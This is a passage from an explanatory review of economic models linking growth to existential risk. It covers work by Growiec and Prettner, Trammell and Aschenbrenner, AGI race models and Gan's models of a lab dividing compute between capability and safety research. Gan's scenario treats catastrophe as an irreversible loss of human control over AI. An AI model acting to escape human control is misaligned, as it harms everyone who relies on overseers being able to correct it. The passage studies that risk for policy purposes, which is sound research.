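δ = δ̄(1 − e^(−ζ(C−1))).

Here C is consumption as a multiple of a bare minimum, ε and ζ set how strongly consumption affects the hazard rate, and δ̄ is a ceiling. With steady growth, the hazard rate rises linearly without limit under the first formula and levels off under the second. Since it never falls in either case, extinction is eventually certain.

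A planner may still accept such an AI, because discounting makes distant catastrophes count for little. Suppose the discount rate is 3%, and growth is 30% a year with AI and 1.75% without it. Under the first formula, a planner with almost logarithmic utility accepts the AI if ε is at most about 0.00087. At that value, the hazard rate starts at about 0.9% a year and doubles within 36 years, and humanity can expect to last only about 52 years. With γ at 1.5 or 2, the planner refuses unless ε is almost zero. Under the second formula, the highest acceptable ceiling is 1.65% a year with logarithmic utility and 0.009% with γ at 1.5.

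Growiec and Prettner concluded that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Even with logarithmic utility, their planner would give up as much as 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to entirely remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Unlike Jones's spending model, theirs has no term for how much safety the money would buy.

The strictest results, which have γ above 1, also depend on an extremely high value of life. Growiec and Prettner assume that life has zero value at the bare minimum of consumption, and their published cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For comparison, Jones puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the poorest countries. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's work. This largely explains why their planner accepts a one-time extinction risk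 of at most 0.28% in return for 30% growth. With a relative value of life of 6, the same calculation gives about 16%. The high starting level of consumption also flattens the second hazard formula, which begins at about 90% of its ceiling.

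## The rebuilt model, 2024–2026: a peak within decades, by assumption

David Thorstad thought Aschenbrenner's first model was the best argument for the time of perils. But according to a forum summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he objected that the model's hazard rate depends on consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. For example, buying more clothes doesn't make an engineered virus deadlier. If these risks don't depend on consumption, the model gives no strong reason to expect them to fall.

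Trammell and Aschenbrenner's December 2024 version puts technology directly into the hazard rate. In a footnote, they say they believe the new model withstands Thorstad's criticism.

### Technology as the source of danger

Let A be the level of technology, measured by the most that society could consume with it, and let x be the share of that possible consumption that people keep. Actual consumption is Ax. The rest goes on safety, either as spending on things like pandemic detection or as output that society forgoes by banning risky techniques. The hazard rate is

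δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β.

If x stays the same, 1% better technology raises the hazard rate by about α%. Giving up 1% of consumption lowers it by about β%. Technology grows at a constant rate g whatever the planner does.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner made α positive to concede that technology has historically raised the danger and would keep raising it if policy stayed the same. Their evidence is the same rough historical argument as in the first model, that the danger has probably risen even though safety spending has grown. Toby Ord estimated that spending at roughly $100 million a year by 2020, a figure they consider far too low for their purposes.

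They also assumed that β is greater than α, and the reply to Thorstad depends on this. Since x equals C/A, the formula equals δ̄ · A^(α−β) · C^β. When β is greater than α, a society that holds its consumption constant and puts all the gains from new technology into safety becomes safer over time. New technology therefore always brings enough extra capacity to reduce the danger it creates. Someone who doubts that money can buy protection from engineered viruses doubts that β exceeds α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume it does because otherwise catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, and the speed of growth can't affect the outcome. As with the hopeless case in the first model, this is a reason to set aside the possibility that β doesn't exceed α, but it isn't evidence against it.

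### Where the curve turns

At each moment the planner compares the cost of giving up a little more consumption with the benefit of the added safety. Giving up 1% of consumption costs utility in proportion to C^(1−γ). It also lowers the hazard rate by β%, which is worth βδv in the same units, where v is the expected discounted value of civilisation's whole future. While society keeps everything, x is 1 and consumption equals A, so the two sides balance when

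A^(1−γ) = βδ̄A^α · v, or A^−(α+γ−1) = δ̄βv.

The left side of the second equation shrinks as technology improves. The right side grows, because a richer starting point makes a better future possible. Until they meet, the planner sacrifices nothing and the hazard rate rises α times as fast as technology. After that, the planner lowers x to keep cost and benefit equal, so the hazard rate is always C^(1−γ)/(βv). If γ is above 1, v approaches a ceiling of 1/(ρ(γ−1)) while consumption keeps growing. The hazard rate therefore falls exponentially, at a long-run rate of

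g · (β−α)(γ−1)/(β+γ−1).

As in the first model, permanent survival is possible only if γ is above 1.

The rise in risk comes from the assumption that α is positive. The later fall follows from the conditions that β exceeds α and γ exceeds 1. These conditions don't determine the date of either the rise or the fall.

The turn is also abrupt, since the hazard rate starts to fall as soon as the planner makes the first sacrifice. Taken literally, this means that a world already spending money on existential safety has passed its peak hazard rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this abruptness potentially unappealing, and show that small changes to the formula near x = 1 let the hazard rate keep rising for a while as safety spending grows. These changes don't affect the long-run decline, but the date of the peak depends on this part of the formula.

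### A peak about 25 years away

For their simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, ρ at 2% and growth at 2% a year, which are central estimates from macroeconomics. They set α at 1 and β at 2. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so year 75 is 2024. At that point, a year of life is worth four years' consumption and the hazard rate is about 0.1%, again the Stern Review's figure. The chance of surviving forever from 2024 onward is about 65%.

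The hazard rate peaks near year 100, or about 2049. The timing is largely assumed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that they chose δ̄, α and β partly so that the decline would begin around then, "for clarity in illustration".

Their formulas and parameters also imply several figures that they don't report. In the simulated present, the planner would lose a little over twice as much by giving up 1% of consumption as it would gain from the extra safety. Technology has to improve 1.65-fold before the two are equal, which takes 25 years at 2% growth. At 10%, the rate Jones assumed for AI, reaching that threshold would take 5 years if it stayed the same. But faster growth makes the future more valuable, which lowers the threshold, so it would take slightly less.

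The hazard rate peaks at about 0.18% a year. It then falls by only 0.4–0.5% a year and doesn't return to today's level until around 2150. Even on this schedule, most of the risk comes after the peak. Cumulative risk from 2024 onwards is about 0.43, of which roughly 8% comes before the peak, 27% before 2100, and half after about 2185.

The date of the peak depends heavily on the hazard rate assumed for today. With everything else unchanged, doubling that rate moves the peak from 25 years away to about 5, and cutting it to a tenth moves the peak to almost a century away. Nobody has measured the rate well enough to rule out either the higher or the lower value.

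Aschenbrenner's 2019 simulation used the same γ, ρ, value of life and current hazard rate, yet its peak was probably centuries away. The peak comes sooner in the new model because of faster growth and a different hazard formula, not because of new evidence about the danger. In the old model, 1% more safety output lowered the hazard rate by only 0.3%, and safety technology took a long time to build up. In the new one, giving up 1% of consumption lowers the hazard rate by 2% immediately.

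### Why faster growth lowers state risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner were more interested in whether speeding up technology makes humanity safer than in the date of the peak. Suppose first that all risk is state risk, which comes from the technologies that exist. As long as technology keeps advancing, society passes through each level once, and the risk it takes there is the hazard rate multiplied by the time it spends there. In symbols, cumulative risk is

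∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

where Ȧ is the speed of technological progress. Doubling the speed halves the time at every level, and with it the total. The yearly danger may rise sooner, so people living through an acceleration may think it is making things worse, but the risk over all time is lower.

In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap forward in 2024 removes ten years of hazard from the curve and raises the chance of surviving forever by about 0.7 percentage points. Permanently raising growth from 2% to 10% would divide cumulative risk by at least five, which would increase the survival probability from 65% to about 92%.

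Policy strengthens the effect. People who expect faster growth have a more valuable future to protect, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety even before the growth arrives.

Stopping has the opposite result, as it did in the first model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger might be lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if this were repeated enough times, one of them would presumably go wrong. Growth can also be too slow. With the simulation's parameters, humanity has no chance of permanent survival if technology improves forever but no faster than the fifth power of time.

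All this is about the chance of surviving forever. If γ is below 1, that chance is zero. Faster growth can then shorten the expected time until catastrophe, because a civilization that stagnated at a primitive and fairly safe level of technology might survive for a very long time.

### Why the effect on transition risk is ambiguous

Now suppose the danger comes from developing technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by adding the speed of progress to the hazard rate:

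δ = δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^ζ · x^β.

The exponent ζ determines how strongly the yearly risk responds to the speed of technological progress, Ȧ. If x stays fixed, the risk from each step in technology is proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1), because faster progress raises the risk per year but shortens the time the step takes. Faster progress therefore lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1, when doing several dangerous experiments at once is worse than doing them in turn.

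At exactly 1, the two effects cancel, as in Jones's models. There, each proportional improvement in technology carries the same risk however long it takes, so only the stopping point matters directly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner noted in their January 2025 slides that speed can still matter indirectly, since the prospect of a richer future may make the planner more careful.

Once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ−1), which is 5 when β is 2 and γ is 1.5. Before the planner begins to sacrifice consumption, the limit is still 1, and in the simulation the present falls in this earlier period.

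The looser limit also relies on safety measures that cover every experiment at once. Halving consumption for one year halves the danger of every experiment that year, so doing two experiments together requires one year of reduced consumption instead of two. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give wastewater monitoring as a realistic example, because it helps contain any new pathogen no matter how many laboratories are working. Protective equipment is different, since every laboratory needs its own. They describe the exercise as far from a thorough study of transition risk.

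### Bad policy and unequal acceleration

The result that growth brings safety depends on safety policy responding to growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how the result can fail by fixing the path of policy in advance. In their example, the hazard rate is A/(1+t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time, so policies and tools reduce the danger on a schedule that doesn't depend on growth. If technology grows like the square root of 1+t, cumulative risk is 2, and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If technology instead grows like (1+t)^1.2 under the same policy schedule, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

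Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that slowing technology lowers total state risk only if policy failures are severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. Carl Shulman had objected to the first model on the grounds that such failures are normal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a later argument by Shulman and Elliott Thornley that existing policy is far from optimal, and they call for more research on the question. They also warn against reading their result as a case against regulation, because much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from strict regulation arriving sooner.

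Because A stands for all technology, the result applies only when everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together. But governments can support vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this may reduce the danger from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Many proposals about AI are similarly selective, so the result doesn't settle whether they would help.

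### The growth rate with the least risk

In a new version dated 23 December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner combined state risk and transition risk and asked which growth rate minimizes total risk. They concluded that this rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk.

The reasoning appears in passages quoted by 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter. Faster growth lowers state risk, but it also raises transition risk if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. This tradeoff can make the safest growth rate finite, but that rate is above zero as long as there is any state risk. Stagnation is perfectly safe only if existing technology is perfectly safe, an assumption Trammell and Aschenbrenner attribute to the earlier literature.

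The safest growth rate depends heavily on the mix of transition risk and state risk. Suppose transition risk per year rises with the square of the growth rate, state risk per year doesn't depend on growth, and policy doesn't react. The risk of getting from one level of technology to the next is then lowest when the two yearly risks are equal. On Trammell's earlier guess that about four fifths of today's risk would remain if growth stopped, doubling the growth rate would raise transition risk from a fifth of today's total to four fifths, matching state risk, so the safest rate is twice today's. If the proportions were reversed, the safest rate would be half of today's. The claim that the safest rate is positive is therefore quite robust, but it is little help in deciding whether the world should currently speed up or slow down.

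### Racing firms instead of a planner

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the single planner with competing firms. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more dangerous when it does.

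The model also has a critical market size, above which firms keep racing even though they expect to lose by achieving AGI. Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but its effect on the danger reverses at the critical size. So more wealth doesn't reliably reduce the danger when firms compete, although it does when a planner is in charge. The model has no hazard rate that rises and falls over time, but it suggests that competition can bring the dangerous period forward without also hastening the response that is supposed to end it.

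But a race doesn't have to remove the wealth effect. In the draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) found that if racing raises consumption, the competitors eventually stop racing once they are rich enough, though the outcome is still often inefficient.

### Danger that rises and ends within 18 months

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studied a much shorter period, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. A single regulated lab divides its growing computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan took the main numbers, which are judgments rather than estimates, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the period lasts 18 months at full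 speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

In this scenario the hazard rate climbs from about 0.5% a month to a level that would give a 70% chance of catastrophe if it lasted a month. Gan chose the hazard function so that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when the period does, for example because an expert-level AI that is still under control could help to align its successors. The hazard rate therefore rises and drops to zero within two years, but the drop is assumed and doesn't come from people becoming rich enough to choose safety.

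Gan's hazard rate includes both state and transition risk, and he used it to test the effect of slowing down. If safety research doesn't reduce risk, stretching the 18 months to 30 by limiting the computing power for capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer with each dangerous model. This agrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner. But if safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, pausing for a year at the start and using the freed computing power for safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, because what the lab learns during the pause protects every later model. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model, by contrast, giving up consumption reduces the hazard only while it lasts, so a pause has no such benefit.

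The value of a pause also depends on when it happens. If the lab keeps devoting its usual small share of computing power to safety, an extra month of waiting lowers total risk until about month 16 and raises it after that, when the current model is already very dangerous and little of the risk can still be prevented.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) then asked when the lab should do its safety work. In the growth models of Jones and Aschenbrenner, the share of resources going to safety rises as people get richer. Gan instead found that when the computing power for safety comes from customers, the lab should generally use more of it early, relative to what customers receive, unless safety research becomes productive much faster later on.

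Gan gives three reasons for the difference. The regulator's limit counts lost customer services equally at every date, so waiting to be richer brings no advantage. Safety learning depends on its share of computing power, not the amount, so later growth in computing power doesn't speed it up. And the danger again ends when the 18 months do, so knowledge gained earlier can reduce more of the risk.

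When customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received over the period, early safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Capability still advances on the same dates, so the danger comes no later. Taking the computing power for safety work from capability research instead also delays the danger. Halving that research delays the end of the period by about four months.
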